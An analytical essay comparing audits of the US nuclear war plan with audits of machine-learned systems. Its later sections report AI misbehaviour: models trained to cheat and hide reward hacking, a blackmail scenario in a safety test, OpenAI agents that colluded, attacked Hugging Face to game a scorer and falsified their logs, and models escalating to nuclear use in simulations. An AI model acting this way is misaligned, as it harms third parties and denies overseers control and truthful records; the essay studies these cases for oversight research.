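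Lemnitzer replied on 11 October. He did not object to striking first, which the SIOP already allowed, but he wrote that a flexible response was impractical because the country had too few weapons that could survive an attack. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection, which left Kennedy with no military alternative to SIOP-62's massive attack. Khrushchev dropped his deadline six days later.

Kaysen had most of the advantages an auditor could want. He could see detailed figures, he worked for the president, and the crisis lasted for months. He found the plan's main weakness and proposed a remedy, but he could not make the planning staff work on it. Only Kennedy could have done that, and there is no record that he sent the order.

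### What SIOP-63 added

With SIOP-63, "option" began to mean a choice of targets. The Joint Chiefs' guidance used early versions of the three tasks that Nixon later heard about: attacking nuclear forces (Task I), other military targets outside cities (Task II) and targets in cities (Task III).

The two options for striking first covered Task I alone or Tasks I and II, and held back the forces for the remaining tasks. The other three, for use on warning that an attack had begun, covered Task I, Tasks I and II, or all three. Under any option the president could leave out China or any of the satellite states. He could also use only the alert force, or only SAC and the Polaris submarines. According to the official history, these choices gave him as many as 4,000 courses of action.

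That number makes the plan seem more flexible than it was. The guidance required planners to favor Option V, the largest, when the needs of two options conflicted. They assigned forces to Option III last, because they thought it was unlikely to be used, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever order it. The country had so few missiles, and needed them so early in the attack, that planners could not keep any in a protected reserve.

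The choices also depended on communications. One aircraft could have different targets under different options, so its crew had to know which option the president had chosen. According to the history, a nuclear attack would probably damage or destroy the centralized control that a selective response required. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, who had been the planning staff's deputy director, doubted that the communications would work and preferred to trust each commander to do his best with what he had. If he was right, a president who chose to spare the cities could not have been sure that every crew would receive the order.

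SIOP-63 was in force during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to the National Security Archive, Robert McNamara said years later that in a crisis he would have been able to "cut back on the strike options". He had some basis for saying so, since the plan provided for withholding strikes. Adding an attack that the planners had not prepared would have been much harder.

The five options still differed very little in scale in 1971, according to figures that Burr took from a White House study.

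| Option | Weapons | Installations attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first: nuclear forces and top command centers | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Strike first: these and other military forces | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Strike first: everything | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliate: nuclear and other military forces, and top command centers | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliate: everything | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest attack used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. In a first strike, expanding the attack from military targets to all targets took only 700 more weapons but roughly tripled the number of installations attacked, partly because many stood close together and one weapon could destroy several. The choice mattered enormously to people in the cities, but would have meant much less to a Soviet officer who saw over 3,000 weapons coming and had to guess their targets.

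Leaving out whole countries did not change the scale of an attack much either. The plan assigned about 600 weapons to the largest attack on China. A president who chose the biggest option but withheld all of them would still have launched about 3,600.

### Command posts that could start a war but not run one

A small attack is only useful if the government can then find out what the weapons hit, judge how the enemy is responding, and send new orders. The Pentagon study that Kissinger requested in 1969 found that the country's command posts were inadequate for this. An enemy attack could destroy both the command center in the Pentagon and its backup at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, and the airborne command post had only "limited capability".

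The study is still secret, so Burr relies on an official history written six years later, which called the study's conclusions "gloomy". Those conclusions agree with what SAC's historians had written about communications in 1964, and they help explain why the planners wanted to settle so much in advance. A short message naming an option might get out before the command centers were destroyed, but a president who counted on adjusting the attack during its execution might have been unable to send his next order.

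### The choice a president has now

In 1948, the National Security Council adopted the rule that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in its 2024 report on nuclear guidance. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the president's power comes largely from policy tradition, supported by the constitutional role of commander in chief. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for a president to have this authority, and that "history had given him this power".

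Harry Truman's experience in 1945 shows that sole authority can give a president little control over a plan other people have already made. The first memo he read about the atomic bomb assumed that the United States would use it and that the target would be Japan. Army officers wrote the order to bomb Hiroshima and the other cities on the list, and the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved it. The order also directed General Carl Spaatz to drop more bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman later intervened to stop the bombings. Halting the plan was easier for him than redesigning it, as it had been for leaders in 1914.

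A president under attack today could have only a few minutes to choose a response. In the Nixon years, radars gave about fifteen minutes' warning of Soviet missiles. Satellites can now detect a launch sooner, but a missile from Russia still takes only about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. In that time, officers have to confirm the warning and reach the president, and crews have to receive his order and launch.

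The president would have to decide quickly mainly because an attack could destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. Submarines at sea would probably survive, so a president could wait and retaliate later. This weakens Lemnitzer's 1961 objection that the country had too few survivable weapons to hold any back. Waiting would still be a hard decision, because the president and his command posts might not survive.

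The advisers on the president's emergency call have no veto, and in a few minutes they could rarely work out the effects of a withhold that nobody had studied beforehand.

In a slower crisis, a president can ask for a new attack plan. Strategic Command can now design attacks during a crisis, as Carter's 1980 directive required, instead of relying only on prepared ones. There is little public information about how long this takes. Planners could probably prepare a strike with a few missiles in hours or days, because it avoids most of the work that took the SIOP-63 planners months. Ballistic missiles need no corridors through air defenses, and a handful of them creates few timing conflicts. A large attack on a country the planners had not studied would take much longer.

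This is an improvement on what Kennedy had during the Berlin crisis, but faster planning leaves less time for checking. Even when an edition of the SIOP took eighteen months to write, the planners' mistakes could go uncorrected for years. If Strategic Command writes a new strike overnight, a civilian reviewer might have only the next morning to find out what the planners counted as a city or whether their casualty estimate included fire.

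## How a machine-learned system is audited

A civilian reviewing the nuclear war plan could look up the planners' definition of a city once they let him see it, but a learned policy contains no such definition. Its designers choose a structure, usually a long series of simple arithmetic operations. A training program then adjusts the numbers in it, often billions of them, by tiny amounts until the system's choices score well. Nobody decides what any single number should be, and one choice may depend on a large share of the numbers.

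An auditor can have a complete copy of a learned policy and still be unable to tell how it would treat cities. A learned policy is also harder to correct than a written plan. Planners can delete a bad rule from a written plan, but engineers usually have to retrain a learned policy and then check whether anything else changed.

Auditors test how the system behaves, examine its internal workings, and read the records it leaves. Much of the recent work is on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, and on agents, which are language models set up to take actions on a computer.

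### Testing its behavior

The simplest approach is to test the system on many situations and count its failures. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent.

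This may be good enough for a system that makes small, reversible decisions. But the result doesn't rule out almost daily failures in a system used 1,000 times a day. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor wrote ten crises and reworded each one 300 times. If the system responds the same way to every rewording of a crisis, the auditor has effectively run only ten trials, and can claim only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent.

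Even a perfect test result applies only to situations like those tested. An auditor of a system that reads medical scans can collect thousands of real scans from the hospitals that will use it. There have not been thousands of real nuclear crises, so an auditor of a system meant for them would have to invent test cases, and the next real crisis might differ from those in a way nobody thought of.

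A language model may also recognize a test. Apollo Research, which examines AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs that a model was aware of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one training run. The increase doesn't prove that the model behaved better because of this awareness. But if a system behaves differently when it detects a test, more trials of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

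### Looking inside

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used interpretability to look inside Anthropic's Claude models for patterns linked to words that a model could say but had not said.

A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, its working state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a small change in h would change the list at the final layer, both for the current word and for later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts, which gave one table of numbers for each layer:

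J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying h by J gives a rough forecast of the final state. The model's last step then turns this forecast into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the researchers read the words with the highest scores. Averaging over many texts removes the effects of any one text and shows what a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say.

The researchers tested whether these words played a part in the model's answers by changing them. They gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

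The method can also find faults that don't show in a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high in the readout at the start of the model's answers, but rarely did in a normal version of the model. Another model had learned to exploit the biases of the automated graders used in training and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even on unrelated questions.

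Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also describes using the method to check one of the company's own safety tests. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email and came across evidence that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never resorted to blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its readout before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words and ran the test again, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Suppressing the patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways, so this doesn't establish how it would behave in a real office, but it is a good reason to doubt the original result.

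The method gives far less than a full account of a decision. The patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the readout is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, though the researchers have extensions for longer phrases. The readout also doesn't show how the words relate to one another. An auditor who saw "threat", "city" and "withhold" would not know whether the model was about to recommend sparing the city.

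Some decisions may bypass these patterns. When the researchers removed them, the model still answered multiple-choice questions and picked facts out of a passage about as well as before, though it could no longer reason through several steps. In another experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, but continued it in Spanish when asked to. An auditor relying on the readout would have wrongly predicted that it would continue in French. A system trained to choose targets many thousands of times might also make those choices automatically, without using these patterns.

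The researchers also knew what was wrong with the deliberately mistrained models, so they knew which words to count. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would have to work out which of the many words in the readout mattered.

### Logs and stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Agents also leave a record of the commands they ran and the messages they sent. After an accident, an auditor can use these records to reconstruct what happened and what the system seemed to be trying to do.

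In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited in METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

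The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' shared message board. They could follow how the attack developed by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Someone who knew only about the break-in might have assumed they were stealing the answers.

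The agents' reasoning also showed that they had recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped them.

However, the records were not entirely reliable. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skillful ones would have been harder to spot. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

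The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that it had lied. Admiral Burke raised a similar concern in 1960 when he objected to letting the target planning staff test its own plan.

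The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. Even so, these conditions were much better than those the Pentagon gave the GAO, because the investigators worked from the original records and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

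The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behavior. Covering that would have meant tracing the behavior to particular training runs and judging whether the company's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. An auditor would have that much time after most accidents, but not during a nuclear crisis.

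A chain of thought is also helpful only if it contains the reasoning that led to the action. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*).

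On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do, without knowing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that model.

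The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached at least a given level.

| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading without the record of what each model chose. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, which escalated choices that were already extreme, although some of Payne's footnotes still describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. None of the models picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing.

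GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. An auditor who had tested it only without deadlines would have found it fairly restrained and had no warning of how much a deadline would change its behavior.

Gemini made this mistake on the last turn of one game. It noted that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2 had described its choice as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An auditor whose log contained only that description would have had a very poor idea of the attack.

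The results come from only 21 games, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the change. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also points out that Payne ran every game in English. More importantly, a model playing a ruthless leader in a game may not give the same advice to a real president, so the percentages don't show how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear attack in a real crisis.

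Language models have also escalated outside Payne's game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment that put five other models through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it. These results are reason enough not to assume that a language model that is polite in conversation will be cautious about nuclear weapons.

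### Machine learning in military planning

No learned system is publicly known to make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Much less is known about whether such systems do supporting work, such as sorting intelligence on targets or drafting attack options. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, describes militaries as rapidly bringing AI into all their operations, "including potentially nuclear command, control, and communications".

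Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to put leading AI models on all the Pentagon's networks, including classified ones, and issued a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force, according to Lawfare. Nuclear planners presumably use some of those networks, but this does not show that they use the models to choose targets.

The department has also been loosening restrictions. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. In June, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

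### Rules on human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar commitments. The governments have not agreed on what human control requires or how to check it. Russia has opposed putting terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

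The American commitment is broader than the one with China. In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions as well. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a weapon system has a human in the loop if a person must select and authorize its specific targets. A person could meet that requirement by approving a target list that a learned system drafted, without knowing how the system chose them.

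US law is weaker than some legislators wanted. In 2024 the House voted to ban federal funding for launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control, according to *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024) by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that supported the ban. The final defense act for fiscal 2025 instead contained the policy statement on "positive human actions". The act also said that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The section's title, recorded in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, labels it a "sense of Congress", a term Congress normally uses for statements of opinion.

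Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, reads it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*). If that is right, a learned system could help determine what a president believes is happening, even though he alone still gives the order. With only a few minutes to decide, he could hardly check whether the system's warning was correct.

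The following year's defense act dealt more directly with auditing. It included a framework for assessing and overseeing the AI models the Pentagon uses, as LawAI notes, and gave Congress more information about autonomous weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the act for fiscal 2027 would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. This difference matters because many of the faults that Miller's team found were in the targeting, and the rule that only a president could order a launch did not help reveal them.

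The draft would also make the military keep records of the data and logic that autonomous weapons use to select targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which may make those checks difficult.

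The House passed its own, less detailed version of the act in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department*. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed the act among Congress's unfinished business.

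## Whether being written down makes a routine easier to audit

A law that makes the military record how a weapon selects its targets can work only if someone can put the selection into words. Nuclear war planners had to write down at least the results of their selection, because crews needed written aim points. Many people think the great advantage of a plan over a learned policy is that the plan is written down. The American nuclear plan and the plans of 1914 give reasons both to believe in that advantage and to doubt it.

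### What a text gives a critic

A critic of a written plan can point to the part they object to. When General Shoup complained in 1961 that SIOP-62 had a single target list for the Soviet Union, China and their allies, General Power could not deny that there was only one list. A learned policy also stays the same until someone retrains it, so an auditor can copy it and re-examine it later. But nobody can identify the number in it that makes it treat China and the Soviet Union alike.

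A reader can also trace a fault in a written routine to its source. Franklin Miller's team traced the 725 weapons aimed at Soviet transportation to a rule about railroad yards and bridges, so they could argue about the rule instead of each bridge. To find the rule, they had to look outside the plan, to the planners' manual and to intelligence specialists. If the rule had been unwritten, as many of the planners' judgments were in 1960, the team would have had to find an officer who knew it.

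When planners remove the railroad bridges from a war plan, they know that the bridges will survive and the weapons will become available for something else. Other changes have wider effects. If a president spares a country's air defenses, fewer of the bombers that cross it will arrive, but given enough time, planners can list those bombers and recalculate their chances. The difficulty of changing plans also varied in 1914, when Britain could easily leave two divisions at home, while historians still argue about whether Germany could have sent its armies east. An engineer who retrains a learned policy to spare bridges has no list of the other decisions that might change, and must test for side effects without knowing where to look.

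Blame is hard to assign even with signed orders. Eisenhower could tell from the written orders which document he would have to change, but the orders did not settle the argument over who was responsible for the overkill in SIOP-62.

### Faults that lasted for decades

These advantages matter little if nobody reads the plan. Presidents and Congress's auditors saw only summaries. The plan itself was a mass of calculated assignments, and even Kistiakowsky could not fully follow how the staff had made them. For about two decades, the option meant to spare cities left many of them on the target list. On this view, the readable war plan is an idealization that makes learned systems look worse than they are, and a president who cannot interpret either kind of routine is no safer with the written one.

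The comparison between the SIOP and a learned policy goes too far, however, because an entry in the SIOP means something by itself. It assigns a particular weapon to a particular place. Someone who spent one minute on each of the 12,500 targets that General Butler reviewed would finish in about five working weeks and know a great deal about the plan. Reading a billion numbers in a learned policy at one per second would take almost 32 years and teach the reader practically nothing.

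The survival of the faults is stronger evidence, but they survived for different reasons. Hardly anyone in a position to object knew that the city option was defective, and Miller acted once he had the definitions and the data. Critics inside the military did point out the omission of fire damage, but the planners did not correct it. A readable plan helps people find faults, but someone still has to make the planners correct them.

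### The routine on paper and the routine in practice

Researchers who study organizations have another reason to distrust the text. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, separate two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they talk about "the hiring process". The performative aspect is what specific people do when they carry it out at a specific time and place. A written procedure is an artifact that people may follow, reinterpret or ignore. Pentland and Feldman (2008), in *Designing routines*, use a failed software project to argue that designing an artifact is not the same as designing the routine.

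The officers in Omaha had written guidance for making the plan, but for years they followed it loosely. Someone who had read only the guidance would have had a completely wrong idea of what a president could order. The planners' work also produced the plan itself, and Miller's team discovered the gap by comparing the two documents. Most routines leave much less evidence of what people did, so a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors wash their hands, for example, has to watch them.

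Carrying out the plan was a separate routine, which nobody has ever performed. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) describes routines that changed as participants responded to the results of earlier rounds. Crews rehearsed their parts of the SIOP, but they had no results from a full execution to learn whether the whole plan worked. Its execution could have differed greatly from the written plan, as happened on the Nagasaki mission.

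A learned policy has an advantage over a written manual here. In *Accountable Algorithms*, an article by computer scientists and lawyers, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) observe that software both describes and causes what a computer does. An auditor who has the policy's file can therefore examine the software that will run, whereas a manual only tells people how to act. This advantage shrinks when people decide how to use the system's output. If officers accept some of the targets a learned policy recommends and replace others, their choices are part of the routine but are not in the file.

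### What the successful auditors had

Perhaps the form of the plan mattered less than who inspected it. An auditor needed time, technical expertise, authority over the planners' papers, and a career that did not depend on the planners. Kistiakowsky lacked time, Kaysen could not give the planning staff orders, and the GAO could not get the plan. Miller's team eventually had everything it needed, and its review led to large cuts.

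This explanation fits most of the cases, though there are only a handful. Butler is an exception because, although he may have been independent in outlook, he ran the command whose plan he was reviewing. The end of the Cold War also helped, and nobody can say how much Miller would have achieved with the same authority in 1979.

A bigger problem with concluding that the form of the routine made no difference is that all of these auditors were examining a written plan. Their experience shows that a written plan was not enough without the right auditor, but we can't infer from it that the right auditor would have managed without one.

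To learn what the written plan counted as a city, Miller needed a definition and a list of coordinates. If he had arrived in Omaha with full authority and found a learned policy instead, he would have had to experiment. He might have placed an imaginary factory at 20 distances from a city's center, in each of eight directions, and recorded when the policy attacked it. Doing this for 200 cities would have taken 32,000 runs, which a computer could finish quickly. But the policy's choice might also have depended on the season, the number of weapons left, the enemy's last move and other conditions. With five such conditions, each with ten possible values, testing every combination would have taken 3.2 billion runs. He would have had to test a sample and hope that it included the combinations that mattered.

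A good auditor could still accomplish a lot. In six days, METR's investigators worked out much of what OpenAI's agents were trying to do. With more authority and time, such a team could examine the training data, compare earlier versions of the system and question its engineers. But its methods might fail to find a serious fault, and retraining might fail to remove one. The right auditor is probably necessary for either kind of routine. For a learned policy, the builders must also have made a system that people can check, because a letter from the president cannot make it checkable later.

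### The double-standard debate

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics demand more openness from machines than from people. They point out that an official's stated reasons may not describe how the official reached a decision, because people often misunderstand their own motives and invent explanations afterwards. Judges who have settled on a fair outcome may then look for a precedent that supports it, and appeal courts can review a judge's discretion only within narrow limits. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords suggested delaying some uses of neural networks until they could explain their decisions fully. Zerilli and colleagues replied that the people now making such decisions cannot meet that standard either.

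Zerilli and colleagues take their alternative from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations based on an object's physics, its design, and its apparent beliefs and aims. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she has overspent and wants to save for a house, those reasons explain her choice without an account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to give explanations at the same level, such as which factors counted and what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer's system could show a driver that she would have qualified for the lowest rate if she had done no more than 10 percent of her driving at night.

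The philosophers argue that the required standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. For high-stakes decisions, such as those of an official who can deploy the armed forces, they favor regular reviews of the decider's performance. Evidence of qualifications may be enough when less is at stake. This is hard to apply to nuclear war, because there is no record of performance to review. Auditors would have to rely on simulations and qualifications in the case where mistakes matter most. The philosophers also exclude autonomous weapons from their claim that built-in bias is a smaller problem for algorithms than for people.

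The SIOP shows that ordinary reasons are useful but limited. When an officer explained why the plan attacked every stage of tank production, Miller's team could see that his reason was poor without knowing anything about his brain. The description "withhold attacks on cities" was also easy to understand, but a president who relied on it would have been wrong, and someone had to examine the design to discover that.

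Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, using the example of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers need to know about the sensor, and being told that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing would not help them. The two philosophers add that people can choose and change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain's, and are therefore more responsible for what the algorithm does.

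The Boeing system was conventional software with rules that engineers had written, so the example is of little use for judging learned policies in particular. It applies quite well to war plans, which people also design and can change. If designers should meet a high standard of openness with the public about such systems, the planners in Omaha should have met one with the president.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also make an argument specific to learned systems. They imagine a network that finds dogs in pictures using 1,200 color values. One of the features it relies on is the seventh power of the first value, divided by the cube of the second, then multiplied by the fourth and by the cube root of the fifth. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. Software might produce a simpler, readable explanation, but people could not tell whether it accurately described what the network computes.

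The philosophers conclude that people must then rely on explanations of the design. Their example suggests that such explanations will not help much, because the formula describes that step completely and an auditor still would not know which pictures the network will get wrong. Interpretability has improved since 2021, and researchers can now connect some of a model's internal patterns to words, but they cannot do this for much of its activity.

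In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that people are as opaque as machines, but argues that their hidden processes are safer because they are stable and much the same from one person to the next. AI systems develop quickly, from different data and with different goals, so they may go wrong in unfamiliar ways. In Payne's games, a deadline made GPT-5.2 far more likely to use nuclear weapons, which fits this worry.

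The target planners' behavior was stable too, but not very safe. They ignored fire damage for decades, which allowed Lynn Eden to trace and explain the habit. Because they shared it, they were unlikely to correct one another. Familiar mistakes are an advantage only when someone outside the group knows about them and can act on them.

Lawyers have had a similar argument about ordinary government decisions. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, favors keeping the human standard of explanation when officials use AI, so that the agency remains fully responsible and people can question it in ordinary language. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, asks whether transparency is the right remedy for automated decisions. When Dick Cheney asked why the plan aimed so many weapons at Soviet transportation, an answer in ordinary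 language would have been useful, but he needed someone with access to the plan to find it.

### Why reading the code is not enough

Kroll and colleagues doubt that access to a text makes a system accountable, even when people wrote every line. Most officials cannot read source code, and experts often have trouble predicting what it will do. Their example is Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users. It came from a common programming mistake, passed a review, and remained for two years in code that anyone could read. Commercial tools designed to catch such mistakes also missed it. For a learned system, the source code shows how it was trained but not the rule that training produced.

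They recommend building in ways to check a system from the start, including some that work when its details must stay secret. With a cryptographic commitment, the owner publishes a kind of digital seal on a secret file, and anyone who later receives the file can tell whether the owner changed it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the file has some property without revealing the rest of its contents. In principle, a modern planning staff could use these tools to show a senator that no aim point lay inside certain city boundaries, without giving him the target list.

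The senator would have to choose the boundaries himself. If he left that to the planners, they might draw 24 circles and give him a valid proof that the plan spared those circles. Kroll and colleagues warn lawmakers that when a law is vague, programmers end up deciding the details, although they may know little about the policy and are unlikely to face political consequences. Target planners knew their subject well, but vague orders for "limited" attacks also let them decide the details.

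The article acknowledges that such proofs also do not show that a rule is sensible. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim 2017) replies that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. Similarly, proving that the planners had obeyed their orders would not have changed the plan to aim 69 warheads at the missile defense site near Moscow.

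### The five tests compared

| Test | Written war plan | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Officers can present a summary and withhold the plan. | Owners can present test results and withhold the system. A full copy is easy to hand over but hard to interpret. |
| Understanding | Each assignment has a meaning. Specialists can find major faults in weeks or months. | Individual numbers have no clear meaning. Auditors rely on tests, records and partial readings of the internal workings. |
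| Checking the calculations | Auditors can rework the formulas, but need the planners' reasons for any judgments. | Auditors can rerun decisions, but may not be able to identify the assumptions behind them. |
| Conformity with orders | Auditors can compare the targets with the guidance if they have the definitions and coordinates. | Auditors can compare its choices with the guidance, but only in the cases they try. |
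| Change in a crisis | Leaders can omit prepared parts quickly. Larger changes take longer, and planners can trace many of the effects. | The system may respond to a new instruction in seconds. Retraining takes longer, and either change may have unexpected effects. |

The advantage of a written plan is clearest in the tests of understanding and conformity, where Miller's team made its most important discoveries. Access depends mostly on who controls the plan or system.

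The comparison is closer for calculations. A computer can repeat a learned policy's arithmetic exactly if the auditor has the same inputs and a record of any random choices. Nobody could rerun an officer's judgment that way. But a critic of the SIOP could ask why the planners thought a weapon had a 74.5 percent chance of arriving, whereas a learned policy might pick up an equally questionable assumption from its training data without anyone stating it.

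In a crisis, leaders would be tempted to use a learned policy because it is fast. A president could ask for an attack plan that left out China and receive one almost immediately. His advisers could check that none of the targets was in China, but they might not have time to find out whether the rest of the plan still made sense.

### Unread or unreadable

Nixon's lack of interest in the SIOP is very weak evidence of whether he could have understood it. Better evidence comes from Rathjens, Butler and Miller's team, who all found serious faults in the plan once they could see it. Their later accounts may exaggerate some of this, but none of them had to develop new scientific methods to inspect the plan.

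These readers were specialists or had specialists to help them, so not every politician could have read the plan unaided. To audit it, though, politicians need only a trusted delegate who can read it. Kistiakowsky's difficulties are more troubling because he was an expert. But the part he found unclear was the planners' logic, which they had not fully written down. His experience doesn't show that the recorded parts were unreadable, but it is a reason to make planners record their judgments.

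A written plan offers no protection while nobody reads it, as Heartbleed showed for code, but its faults remain there for the next reader to find. Miller discovered in the 1980s what someone with the same papers could have discovered in 1962. Owners of learned policies could get some of this benefit by keeping old versions for later auditors with better methods. A more diligent president could have solved Nixon's problem, but even an auditor with full access and a year to work could currently miss a dangerous tendency in a learned policy.

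### Thousands of trial crises

Nobody ever tried the SIOP as a whole, whereas a learned policy can be run through thousands of simulated crises quickly. This matters because reading can miss faults that appear only in use. Kroll and colleagues mention a medical radiation machine that entered service based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug let it give unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths. SAC would surely have learned something from thousands of realistic trials of its plan, especially about whether orders would get through. Instead, Power tried to stop other commands from running war games that included his forces.

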